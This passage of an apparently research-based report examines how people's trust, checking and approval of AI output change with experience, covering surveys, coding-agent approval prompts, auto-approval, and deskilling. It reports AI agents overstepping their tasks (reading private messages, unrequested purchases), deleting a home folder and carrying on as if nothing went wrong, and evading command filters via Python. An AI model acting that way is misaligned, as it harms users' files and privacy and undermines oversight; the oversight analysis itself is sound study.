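Anthropic describes the skew differently, saying that WildChat contains more casual and creative conversations than Claude's traffic does. Because of this difference, some of the questions that outside researchers tested on WildChat before applying them to Claude produced misleading categories. The two findings are compatible, since WildChat's users can look like enthusiasts compared with people who use an assistant in a search engine and still look casual compared with people who use Claude for work. Both comparisons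 suggest that WildChat has an unusually large share of creative writing.

Developers could correct part of the skew by removing templates and giving each person equal weight, but the data would still lack prompts from people who never visited the site.

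## Trust and checking among regular users of chat assistants

It is hard to tell whether familiarity with an assistant makes people check its replies less. This is because most researchers have asked people how much they trust an assistant instead of counting the errors they catch, and people's trust can change without their reliance on it changing.

### What users report about trust and checking

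*What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?* (Bouyzourn and Birch, 2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh, two-thirds of them in computer science. Students who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust in it at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for those who used it less. Students who said they understood how language models work trusted it less than the rest did, with averages of 3.06 and 3.35. Both differences were statistically significant, though the second only barely (p = 0.049).

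The survey took place only once, so it can't show whether frequent use builds trust or students who already trust ChatGPT use it more. In interviews, one student described trusting ChatGPT more after checking its answers and finding them accurate or close enough. Another had begun to trust it for gathering information, but trusted it less after looking up its references and finding that they didn't exist. People who stop checking lose much of the evidence that could correct their trust.

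*Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) reports a survey that asked 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, how hallucinations (false but plausible statements by a language model) had affected their trust. About half (49%) reported no change, 20% a small loss and 31% a large one. Some of those who reported no change may have been wary from the start.

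Some respondents trusted the assistant less when the stakes were higher. One trusted it completely when a mistake would be harmless, but only 70–80% when the answer had to be right. If the answers that regular users stop checking are mainly trivial, their average rate of checking will fall without much harm.

People can't learn from errors they don't notice, however. Of the respondents who had encountered hallucinations, 58% said they recognized them mainly by the poor quality of the content. They would probably miss a single wrong date in a fluent answer. And 14% of users weren't sure whether they had encountered any.

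Survey estimates of how many people check AI output also vary. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and an EY survey in which fewer than a third of users checked regularly. In the American survey by Kelley and colleagues, 75% said they checked at least sometimes. These results may describe similar behavior, because "sometimes" includes a person who checks one answer in fifty. None of the surveys shows whether the same people used to check more.

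### Six waves of questions and many dropouts

To see how individuals change, researchers have to question the same people repeatedly. The Leibniz-Institut für Wissensmedien (IWM) in Tübingen, Germany, did this with an American panel from late 2024 to mid-2025. IWM's project page, *A longitudinal study on the perceptions and dynamics of human-AI interaction*, describes six waves of questions about trust, self-confidence and willingness to hand tasks to AI. Ehrhardt's *From Creepiness to Delegation* reports 1,007 participants in the first wave and 434 in the last.

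A podcast summary, WRKdefined's *Navigating the Evolving Landscape of Human Reliance on Generative AI*, reports that people in a six-wave American study became less willing to delegate tasks and disclose information to AI. The decline was largest for personal matters, while willingness to delegate professional writing stayed fairly stable. The summary doesn't name the study or give the size of the decline, but the study's design and size match those of the IWM panel. Ehrhardt's conference abstract lists analyses but no results, and the institute's descriptions of the panel don't mention a decline, so the claim rests on a secondhand account.

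Many people left the panel, which could affect the result. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025), a draft description of the data, reports 514 people in the last wave. Ehrhardt reports 434, perhaps because of stricter exclusions. By either count, about half or more of the original participants had left. The last column below shows the averages for those who left, derived from Henestrosa's other figures.

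| | All 1,007 at the start | The 514 in the last wave | The 493 who were missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average age | 38.7 | 40.4 | 36.9 |
| Women | 49% | 53% | 45% |
| Education (scale of 1 to 6) | 4.37 | 4.15 | 4.60 |
| Household income (scale of 1 to 6) | 3.51 | 3.36 | 3.67 |

The people who left were younger, better educated and better paid on average. If they were also more willing to delegate, their departure alone would have lowered the panel's average willingness. Ehrhardt's analysis reduces this problem by comparing each person's answers with their own average over the study, but it can't show how the people who left would have changed. Some may have lost interest in AI, while others may have become enthusiastic about it but grown tired of the questionnaires.

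Dropout also complicates a second trend. The share of participants who used AI rose from 76% to 89%, but dropout alone could produce this rise. If nobody started or stopped using AI, it would still occur if the panel kept 60% of its original users and only 23% of its nonusers. This explanation is more plausible given Henestrosa's notes, which describe the project as focused on users and mention excluding nonusers who didn't intend to start.

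Both trends could be real, since people may use AI for more work emails while still writing condolence cards themselves. Ehrhardt's doctoral research, summarized in IWM's *When and how do we decide to use AI?* (2026), found that trust, willingness to delegate and actual use are related but distinct. People sometimes preferred AI to human experts even though they generally considered it less trustworthy.

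WRKdefined interprets the decline as calibration, meaning that people learned where AI deserves their trust. Supporting that interpretation requires a measure of the AI's accuracy, but the variables in IWM's *Database API Reference* (2025) don't include one. The panel had separate scales for trust, perceived reliance and comfort with delegating, but participants rated themselves on all of them. Someone could delegate fewer personal letters and still become less careful about checking the work emails they do delegate.

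Other studies differ on whether people become more willing to rely on AI. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) asked representative samples of the Swiss public, including people who rarely use AI, the same questions before and after the boom, and found that acceptance of AI in decision-making had fallen. But in *DoubleAgents* (2025), organizers who used an AI agent for scheduling became more comfortable delegating parts of the planning, from roughly 5 to 6.5 on a seven-point scale, and their perceived reliance rose from 4.90 to 5.75. These organizers had seen the agent do the work, while people answering general surveys may have been thinking of news reports.

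### What people do with the answers

People may misjudge how much they rely on AI. *The role of perceived anthropomorphism and anthropomorphic design elements* describes an experiment in which 397 people wrote personal and professional texts with AI. They tended to underestimate how much the AI had contributed, especially to professional texts and when the AI seemed more human. If people make the same mistake in surveys, they will report relying on AI less than they do.

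In another survey, Epoch AI's *One in five workers delegate work to AI*, American workers said they had used 66% of AI outputs unchanged or with minor edits, and had heavily reworked or redone 5%. As with code suggestions, they may have checked the outputs they left unchanged.

Repeated sessions give better evidence of how judgment changes. *When Do Individuals Believe in Themselves Rather Than in Artificial Intelligence?* reports six three-session studies in which people rated companies' creditworthiness with advice from an AI. With experience, people's initial estimates moved closer to the AI's advice. The AI was better at the task, so they may simply have learned from it.

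That kind of learning could still weaken users' checks. Suppose the AI gives too little weight to a company's short-term debts, and its users gradually learn to do the same. Even if they still make a separate estimate every time, their estimates will agree with the AI's mistaken ones, so they won't see the disagreement that would have made a new user look again.

A small pilot suggests that people also believe answers they can't verify. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German university three times over six months. Daily AI use rose from 11 of 21 participants in the first wave to 22 of 23 in the third. On the most complex problem, 48% of answers were correct, and participants' confidence in their answers exceeded their accuracy by about 35 percentage points. They were about 14 points less confident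 that they could prove an answer correct than that it was correct, so they seem to have recognized part of the problem. The groups were tiny and their membership changed between waves, so the pilot can't show that anyone's checking declined.

None of these studies measured how many errors the same people caught in their first week of use and again a year later. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) asked people about hypothetical tasks, so it also doesn't show whether they would keep the same limits on AI after good or bad experiences with it.

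### Updating a belief at half speed

Laboratory experiments can show how people learn from each answer, though they can't reproduce a year of use. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), 240 people in the United States worked with a simulated assistant on three tasks in random order: judging whether sentences were grammatical, planning day trips and answering questions about pictures. The researchers set the assistant's accuracy at 30% for grammar, 60% for trips and 90% for pictures.

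Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the assistant answer. They then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the assistant would be right next time. The researchers compared these estimates with Bayes' rule, the standard mathematical rule for revising a belief in light of evidence. For this task, the rule gives:

*change in belief = (outcome − current belief) / (n₀ + t)*

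The outcome is 1 if the assistant was right and 0 if it was wrong, and t is the number of answers seen, including the latest. n₀ measures how firmly the person held their starting belief, as a number of imagined earlier answers. The researchers estimated it by asking participants beforehand how much one right or wrong answer would change their minds.

Suppose someone initially believes that the assistant is right 70% of the time, with an n₀ of 9, and the first answer is wrong. Under Bayes' rule, the belief should change by (0 − 0.70) / (9 + 1), or −0.07, to 63%. Participants' beliefs moved only about 0.52 times as far as the rule prescribes. At that rate, this person would believe that the assistant is right about 66% of the time.

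The difference grows over the ten rounds. If the assistant gets 3 of 10 answers right, Bayes' rule lowers the estimate of its accuracy to 49%, but someone updating at 0.52 times that rate would still estimate 59%. The true figure is 30%, so this person overrates the assistant by 29 points instead of 19. Slow updating also means that people who start with too little trust keep doing work the assistant could do well.

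Regular users see far more than ten answers, which gives them more time to correct a mistaken belief. But unlike the participants, they rarely see the right answer after every reply. A user who never finds out that a reply was wrong may even count it as a success.

Participants delegated more when they believed the assistant was accurate, and less when they were confident in themselves. They had to choose before seeing the assistant's answer, so the experiment measured how readily they handed over a task, not whether they would catch an error in an answer they had received.

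### From one task to the next

People in the experiment carried some of their opinion of the assistant from one task to the next. When their belief at the end of one task was 10 points higher, their starting belief in the next was about 3 points higher in the main analysis and about 4 points higher in a simpler one. So if one person finished the grammar task at 59% and another at 49%, we'd expect the first to start trip planning 3 or 4 points more optimistic about the assistant.

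Some of this link could arise without any carry-over, because people who are generally optimistic about AI would give high ratings in both tasks. But the assistant's accuracy in the previous task also predicted people's starting beliefs when the researchers left the earlier ratings out of the analysis. General optimism is unlikely to explain that result, because the order of the tasks was random.

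Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset of trust between tasks as the rational standard. This seems too strict. An assistant that does badly at grammar might well be worse than expected at planning, so its record on one task is some evidence about another. Carrying trust over does harm when the tasks differ more than the user assumes, for example when a student trusts an assistant's proofreading and then accepts its references.

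The Edinburgh students' trust in ChatGPT varied by task, and they put little trust in its citations. Yet those who trusted its citations more also tended to trust it more overall, and this link was stronger than for any other task. Bouyzourn and Birch see this as a sign of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine. Both ratings may instead mostly reflect how much a student likes ChatGPT.

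### From one model to another

Trust may also carry over when someone changes models. Biswas and colleagues didn't test this, because participants in their experiment used a single assistant, but they cite work by Richardson and colleagues in which one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones. In Edinburgh, students' trust in ChatGPT was fairly strongly correlated with their trust in language models in general (0.59).

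Leading models differ widely in how often they give a wrong answer instead of declining when they can't answer a question correctly. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reports a rate of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for its predecessor, Gemini 4 Argon.

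Suppose two models each know the answer to 60 of 100 questions. The first guesses on 4% of the other 40, so it gives about 62 answers, of which 1.6 are wrong. The second guesses on 59% of them, so it gives about 84 answers, of which 23.6 are wrong. About 3% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 28% of the second's. A person who learned from the first model that nearly every answer is right, and who keeps the same habits with the second, will face about 15 times as many wrong answers.

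The gap in everyday use is probably smaller. The assumption that both models know 60 answers is invented, and most people's questions involve fewer obscure facts than such a test. But the risk is clearly higher with Carbon, whose rate is nearly three times Argon's even though Carbon is the stronger model overall. A user can face this increase without changing companies.

When a model declines to answer, the user still has to do the task, and people used to a model that always replies may be especially likely to turn to a less cautious one. People who switch from a model that often guesses to one that seldom does may waste time checking answers that are almost all correct.

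### Invented citations in court

Court filings are one of the few places where unchecked chat answers leave a public record. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a lawsuit against an airline, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for a 2023 filing that cited several nonexistent court decisions. That June, a federal judge imposed a $5,000 penalty on him, a colleague and their firm.

The lawyer had never used ChatGPT for legal research before, so he hadn't become complacent through long use. He said he didn't know that it could make up cases. He seems to have expected it to work like an ordinary legal database, where any case that appears in the results exists. He checked once, by asking ChatGPT whether a case was real, and accepted its answer that it was.

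Well-publicized penalties haven't stopped people from submitting material invented by AI to courts. By late 2025, a public database kept by Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, listed several hundred court decisions involving such material. Many of them concerned people who represented themselves and had no legal training.

Like the collection of GPS incidents, a count of court filings found to contain invented cases can't give a rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. Suppose courts find invented cases in 10 of 10,000 AI-assisted filings one year and in 100 of 200,000 the next. The count has risen tenfold, but the rate has halved, from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 2,000. The count also rises when judges and opposing lawyers check more carefully, and it leaves out inventions that nobody noticed.

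Such a list also can't show whether experience makes people careless unless it records how long each person had used AI and how many experienced users filed documents without false citations. A first-time user who doesn't know about hallucinations and a regular user who has stopped looking up cases can submit the same false citation.

Courts have mostly responded by holding the person who signs a filing responsible for it. In US federal courts, Rule 11 already required lawyers to make a reasonable inquiry into the law before filing, whatever tools they used. Some judges have also ordered lawyers to disclose their use of AI or certify that a person has checked the citations. In June 2025, the High Court in London warned that lawyers who cite false cases could face contempt proceedings.

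A certificate is a request for confirmation. It could lead lawyers to look up every case, or they could come to sign it routinely without checking. The penalty gives lawyers a strong reason to check, which most chat users don't have. Looking up a case is also quick, and the result is clear if the case doesn't exist. Finding out whether a real case supports the argument takes longer, so a lawyer who confirms only that each case exists may miss a subtler error.

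### Whether regular users notice disclaimers and hedges

Regular users have probably grown used to the constant notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, but none of these studies tracked whether they still look at it.

In Ryser and colleagues' survey, which used ChatGPT as its example, 18% of users hadn't heard of hallucinations, which suggests that the notice doesn't inform everyone. Some people probably lost trust only when the survey showed them an example. One wrote that it made them feel insecure about every answer AI had ever given them. Another, who had used ChatGPT to summarize many texts, wondered whether to stop using it. A concrete error may therefore affect people more than a general reminder, but it can also push them from too much trust to too little.

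Hedging on a particular answer gives the reader more information for judging it. For *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues had 184 people solve logic puzzles with advice from an AI that stated its confidence. People's accuracy rose by about 20% when the AI's confidence matched how often it was right, but by only about 2% when it didn't, a result compatible with no gain. Participants more often accepted advice given with high confidence, even when it was wrong, and rejected some correct advice given with low confidence.

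Expressed uncertainty can therefore change what people do, and for the worse if it's misplaced. The experiment doesn't show whether readers of chat answers would keep responding to hedges for months. People can also work out the answer to a logic puzzle themselves, but they need another source to check a doubtful historical date. Search users seldom open the sources cited in AI summaries, so some chat users may notice a hedge and still not check the claim.

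Biswas and colleagues suggest showing users a record of performance instead, such as how many factual answers in the session someone has verified. This would give people feedback that ordinary chat lacks, and separate records for each task could limit how much trust carries over from one task to another. The record would work only if someone had checked the answers, and seeing a long run of successes might lead users to stop checking.

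Useful hedges can also create a habit that becomes unsafe later. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 5 of them wrong, and hedges on 10, including 4 of the wrong ones. A regular user learns to check only the hedged answers and catches 4 of the 5 errors with 10 checks. After an update, the assistant still makes 5 errors and hedges on 10 answers, but only 1 of the hedged answers is wrong. With the same habit, the user now misses 4 errors instead of 1. A new user who checks answers at random might notice that some of the confident ones are wrong, but the regular user no longer checks those.

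## Approval prompts in coding agents

When a chat assistant suggests a dangerous command, nothing happens until the user runs it. A coding agent can run the command itself, so many agents ask for approval first. But people who work with an agent all day see many requests, nearly all harmless, so they have good reason to stop reading them.

### What the user approves

A coding agent combines a language model with a program, called a harness, that carries out the model's requests on the user's computer. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work together. The user opens the agent in a project folder and gives it a task, such as fixing a failing test. The model requests an action, such as reading a file, and the harness performs it and returns the result. This cycle can repeat hundreds of times in a session. The harness has built-in tools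 for reading and editing files, and a shell tool that runs any text command the user could type, including one that deletes a folder.

Depending on its settings, the harness pauses before some actions, shows the user the command and waits for a yes or no. Asking first looks like the safest of the four behaviors for new users, who don't yet know what the agent tends to do. They lose little by refusing a request, while a deleted folder may be gone for good. A prompt can also stop harm that they would never find by reading the finished code, such as a command exposing a password.

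In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers who use agents, 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code still often approved at least one type of agent action without looking closely. Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents did this more often than those who didn't. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents and also face more prompts, but awareness of the danger evidently doesn't ensure careful reading.

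### Auto-approval and interruptions by experience

Users can also turn the prompts off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code users who had completed fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval, which lets Claude act without asking, in about 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around 10 sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.

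These figures could mean that experienced users supervise less. They went without approvals twice as often and still let about 91% of turns run uninterrupted. The Decoder, a technology news site, likewise concluded from the study that experienced users grant more freedom but don't intervene much more often.

Anthropic argues that new users rarely need to interrupt Claude because they approve each action in advance, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong. Approving every step also becomes less practical as people hand over more work. In Anthropic's data on expertise, each instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions, compared with 5 for a novice.

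The interruption rate alone doesn't show whether users catch dangerous actions, because many interruptions have little to do with danger. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions came when Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. An interruption comes only after the work has begun, so a user can stop Claude partway through a ten-minute rewrite of the wrong file, but a command that deletes a folder can finish in under a second, before the user can react.

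People can also supervise actively but poorly. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) observed 36 people overseeing agents. The participants ran tests and inspected outputs, but those who missed a hidden defect had not produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed it. The participants' confidence was about the same on every task, even though they found defects much more often on some tasks than on others.

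Anthropic's figures also cover only its own product. Claude Code asked before each action by default at the time, so Anthropic acknowledges that part of the rise in auto-approval may come from people changing a setting they never wanted. The company also notes that software is unusually easy to test, so supervision may develop differently in other fields.

The data are also limited to people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and the study appeared on February 18, 2026. Anyone who reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day. The most experienced users in the study are therefore very heavy users, who may have preferred auto-approval from their first week. Anthropic's comparison of newer and longer-term users' success in chat had a similar weakness.

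### The same reviewers over seven months

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of that problem by following the same people over time. It studied 400 people who each reviewed at least ten pull requests (proposed changes to a project's code) from AI agents. These reviewers judged finished code rather than single actions. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. About half of the reviewers became more approving, and 28% became less so. Comments on specific lines of code fell by 22% between their earliest and latest reviews.

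Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient in general. Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: reviewers learned that the agents deserved more trust, had too much work, or approved by habit. They favor habit, arguing that reviewers with well-founded trust would have approved more changes but inspected them as closely as before.

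That argument seems weak. Better code gives a reviewer less to comment on, and a reviewer with good reason to trust the agent would sensibly inspect less. The agents were updated during the study, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality. The study is therefore good evidence that individuals change, but we can't determine from it how much of the change is a mistake.

### Why a 93% approval rate doesn't prove inattention

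Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93% of permission prompts. It links this to approval fatigue, in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a newer figure of 97%.

Neither figure shows whether people read the prompts. Suppose 1,000 prompts include 5 dangerous commands. A perfectly careful user refuses those 5 and approves the other 99.5%. Another user refuses 70 harmless commands, preferring to do the job differently, and approves the other 93%, including all 5 dangerous ones. The share of code suggestions that programmers accept has the same limitation.

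The rate also leaves out actions that no longer trigger a prompt. By June 2026, about half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without approval. Many of these rules allow any Python program, which in practice allows almost anything.

Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of requests for a single permission. Users may read plans more closely, but plans also contain more to disagree with.

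A better test is to plant a dangerous command and see how many users refuse it. Anthropic did this with 1,053 paid testers working on code in a test environment, changing one prompt partway through each session to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

These percentages are the "share of errors caught" term in the harm formula. Out of 100 dangerous commands, testers let through about 83 early in a session and 95 later. Long sessions increased the harm per dangerous command by only about 14%, because most testers approved the command even when they had seen few prompts. They may have brought the habit of approving prompts from their own work, but the result suggests that approval prompts protect newcomers less than one would hope.

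The testers had no files of their own at risk, which may have made them less careful than usual. Fatigue may not explain the whole decline, since people who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. Anthropic published the results while introducing an alternative to prompts, so it had an interest in showing that prompts work badly. The test covered only single sessions, so we don't know whether a year of approving requests lowers the catch rate further. Anthropic could find out by running the same test on new users and on people with a year's experience.

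Approving some prompts without reading them is reasonable. If one prompt in 2,000 is dangerous and each takes ten seconds to read properly, a user would spend about five and a half hours reading for each dangerous command found. That time would be worth spending to stop a command from deleting a company's customer records, but not to save an hour's work. However, a user who doesn't read the prompts can't tell how much damage a command could do.

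Many people say they read permission requests selectively. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked 107 software practitioners how they handle these requests. About 48% said they read them carefully, 21% approved by default, and 34% had become less careful over time. However, 77% said they look more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges. They may be saving their attention for the requests that matter, but these are self-reports, and most of Anthropic's testers approved a plainly dangerous command.

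### Public reports of damaged files

Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports from February 2024 to March 2026 to see what happens when protection fails. Most describe agents overwriting, deleting or leaking files, though 83 describe weaknesses that had not yet led to demonstrated harm. In 80 reports, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the approval prompt didn't make clear what the command would do. The model's mistakes contributed to 168 reports and failures of the harness to 218; a report can have several causes.

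In one case, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". In a shell command, that symbol normally stands for the user's home folder, so the agent deleted the home folder instead. A user who saw the request would have needed to know what "~" means to catch the mistake. In 40% of the cases with a known outcome, the user could not fully recover what was lost.

We can't calculate an accident rate from this collection, just as we can't from the news reports of GPS accidents. The 80 auto-approved cases make up 28% of the reports. Claude Code users ran 20% to 40% of their sessions on full auto-approval, so that share is about what we'd expect if auto-approval added no risk. The comparison is very rough because the reports cover 13 or more different agents, some probably omit the user's settings, and agents may do more work in auto-approved sessions. The counts also don't show whether experienced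 users had more accidents than new ones.

### When users approve too much

An agent can also do harm with its user's explicit consent. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the assigned task, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

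One group of 34 participants approved or denied each action. Another group of 35 first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later.

In the group that wrote rules, the agent carried out 148 overreaching actions. Users approved 133 of these when asked, and the other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. In this group, 60% of the overreaching actions went ahead, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually.

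This result doesn't fit well with the idea that people approve too much simply because they see too many prompts. The people who wrote rules saw about 11 prompts on average, while the other group saw 18. Perhaps writing rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, though the experiment didn't test this.

Approving an action outside the task isn't always a mistake. All 31 rule writers who were asked whether the agent could call the airport to confirm the flight allowed it, which seems harmless. But 17 of 23 also let the agent read private messages. Yan recruited some of the rule writers later, so the assignment to groups wasn't fully random. The study took participants about 11 minutes, with no real money or messages at stake, so it can't show what people would do after months of use.

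### Security warnings and steering-wheel reminders

People ignored on-screen warnings long before coding agents existed. Salerno and colleagues cite research in which people paid less attention to security warnings after seeing them repeatedly, and studies in which Android users paid little attention to permission requests and often misunderstood them. For example, someone who has safely continued past many browser warnings about expired security certificates may dismiss a warning about a dangerous site out of habit. Other studies they cite found that the way a browser presents a warning affects how people respond, so better design can help.

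Drivers sometimes learn to satisfy a reminder instead of ignoring it. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2024) followed 14 people for a month as they used Tesla's Autopilot for the first time. The researchers were from the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Autopilot steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver has to stay attentive. The system monitored attention mainly by sensing small turns of the steering wheel. If it detected none, it showed a message and a flashing light. If the driver still didn't respond, it added sounds, then slowed the car and switched off automatic steering for the rest of the trip.

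| Week | First-stage reminders per 1,000 miles | Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 284 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 328 | 2.1 |
| 4 | 331 | 1.5 |

By the fourth week, drivers got 26% more first-stage reminders per mile than in the first and 64% fewer escalated alerts. The share of time they spent with both hands off the wheel around the first-stage reminders rose by 33 percentage points. They responded to the reminders faster, so they hadn't stopped noticing them. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers learned how long they could do other things before the alerts escalated. IIHS president David Harkey warns in the institute's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* that drivers will nudge the wheel every few seconds if the system teaches them that this counts as paying attention. In 126 cases, drivers nudged the wheel with a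 knee or another part of the body.

The study was small and had no comparison group, and one driver caused 12 of the 16 lockouts. A reminder also didn't necessarily mean the driver was inattentive, because in about half of the first-stage cases the driver already had a hand on the wheel.

Like Autopilot's check for a turn of the wheel, an approval prompt detects a click without measuring whether the person is paying attention. A developer who expects a prompt every ten seconds can approve each one while reading email. Drivers had a reason to avoid Autopilot's later alerts, which could lock them out of it for the rest of the trip, but a careless approval usually has no consequences, so developers have little chance to learn from it until an action does real damage.

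### Alternatives to approving every action

An agent could ask for approval only before irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates 0.8% of the actions agents took through its API were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. If the same share applied to a coding session of 1,000 actions, the user would see 8 prompts instead of 1,000. At ten seconds each, reading them would take 80 seconds instead of nearly three hours.

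Irreversible actions are hard to identify. Harnesses often filter commands by their text, but an agent blocked from using the usual delete command can delete the same file through a Python program. Zhong and colleagues found that filters of this kind contributed to 52 reports. Some irreversible actions, such as reading a password and sending it elsewhere, also change nothing on the computer. Yan's results give little reason to assume that people will judge prompts carefully just because they see fewer of them.

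Users can reduce the number of prompts by choosing "don't ask again", but according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), such settings silently widen what the agent may do. Someone who permanently allows a text-replacement command after one harmless replacement has also allowed replacements in files they care about. Salerno and colleagues advise developers not to treat repeated approvals as lasting preferences, because the approvals may only show fatigue.

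A sandbox confines the agent to certain files and lets it work within those limits without asking for approval. But it can block legitimate work such as running tests, and users who keep running into the limits may switch the sandbox off. A sandbox also can't protect the files inside it from the agent.

Better descriptions would help people who still read the prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* found that most prompts in commercial products show a raw command on a single line, which gives the user very little information. A request to run "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it permits anything in the script. A clearer prompt might read "This will delete 214 files, 30 of which have no backup." However, the harness often can't determine a command's effects before running it.

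Longer explanations can hide problems too. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) found that people missed small but important errors when a computer-using agent displayed a long record of its steps. Yan's participants approved many overreaching actions even though the prompts described them in plain language.

Automatic review replaces most approval prompts with a second AI system that checks the agent's actions, allowing safe ones and blocking risky ones. Anthropic made it the default for most individual and team users of Claude Code in August 2026, after it blocked far more of the planted commands than the testers did. However, users can see and control less of how these decisions are made, as Michael and Roesner (2026) note in *How Agents Ask for Permission*.

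Agents can also ask when they are unsure. Anthropic found that on the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest ones, and more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches. Users can't answer that with a reflexive yes, though they can still pick the first option without thinking. The main weakness is that an agent won't ask about a mistake it doesn't recognize. In 68% of the cases from Zhong and colleagues where the agent's reaction is known, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. Too many questions would also bring back the interruptions that users wanted to avoid.

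Undo limits the harm from an error without relying on the user to catch it in advance. YoloFS, a file system built by Zhong and colleagues, holds an agent's changes separately until the user accepts them. The agent can inspect the effects of each command and reverse them. In 11 tasks with hidden side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8. In the other 3, the changes were still held separately, so the user could reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded as often as they did without YoloFS, and users had to respond to fewer requests.

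A file system can't undo a sent email or a leaked password, so YoloFS prompts the user before the agent opens sensitive files. The final review is also an approval prompt, and a user who has accepted 200 clean sessions may accept the next one without reading it. Keeping the old versions for another month would give that user time to notice a missing file, but would use some disk space.

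## Skill loss: whether people can still take over

When a coding agent stops at a risky step and leaves the rest to the user, this helps only if the user would do the rest better than the agent. The same is true of telling someone to search a medical database themselves.

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes skill loss among industrial plant operators who watch an automatic system and take over when it fails. They need manual skill to steady the process and knowledge to diagnose the fault. An experienced operator brings the plant to a new setting smoothly with a few adjustments, while an inexperienced one keeps overshooting. Physical skills fade without use, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after a long time spent watching.

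Office workers can lose skills too. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) describes a 2018 study of accountants who had used an automated, non-AI system for more than a decade. By the time they lost access to it, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks.

In an invented example, an assistant hands back the 50 hardest of 1,000 tax returns. It would have made 15 errors on those 50. Accountants who prepare returns every day make 5, so handing them back prevents 10 errors. Accountants who have left their returns to the assistant for three years make 20, so handing them back adds 5 errors.

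### Lost skills, missing skills and giving up

Someone who fails at a task after the assistant hands it back may have lost the skill, never learned it, or not really tried. Only the first is deskilling, which *Artificial Intelligence-Induced Deskilling in Interventional Pulmonology* defines as the decline of a clinician's existing abilities due to less independent practice. A trainee who has always worked with AI may have no such abilities to lose, which some medical researchers call "never-skilling". Other people know how to do the task but give up quickly because they are used to instant answers.

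A low test score doesn't distinguish between these, but they call for different help.

### Colonoscopies on days without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera. One aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their examinations in which they find at least one. Patients of doctors with higher rates are less likely to develop bowel cancer later.

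*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines four Polish centers that introduced AI in late 2021. The software marks suspected growths on the screen. It switched on or off automatically depending on the date, so doctors still did many examinations without it. The researchers compared these examinations with ones from the three months before the centers introduced the AI. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

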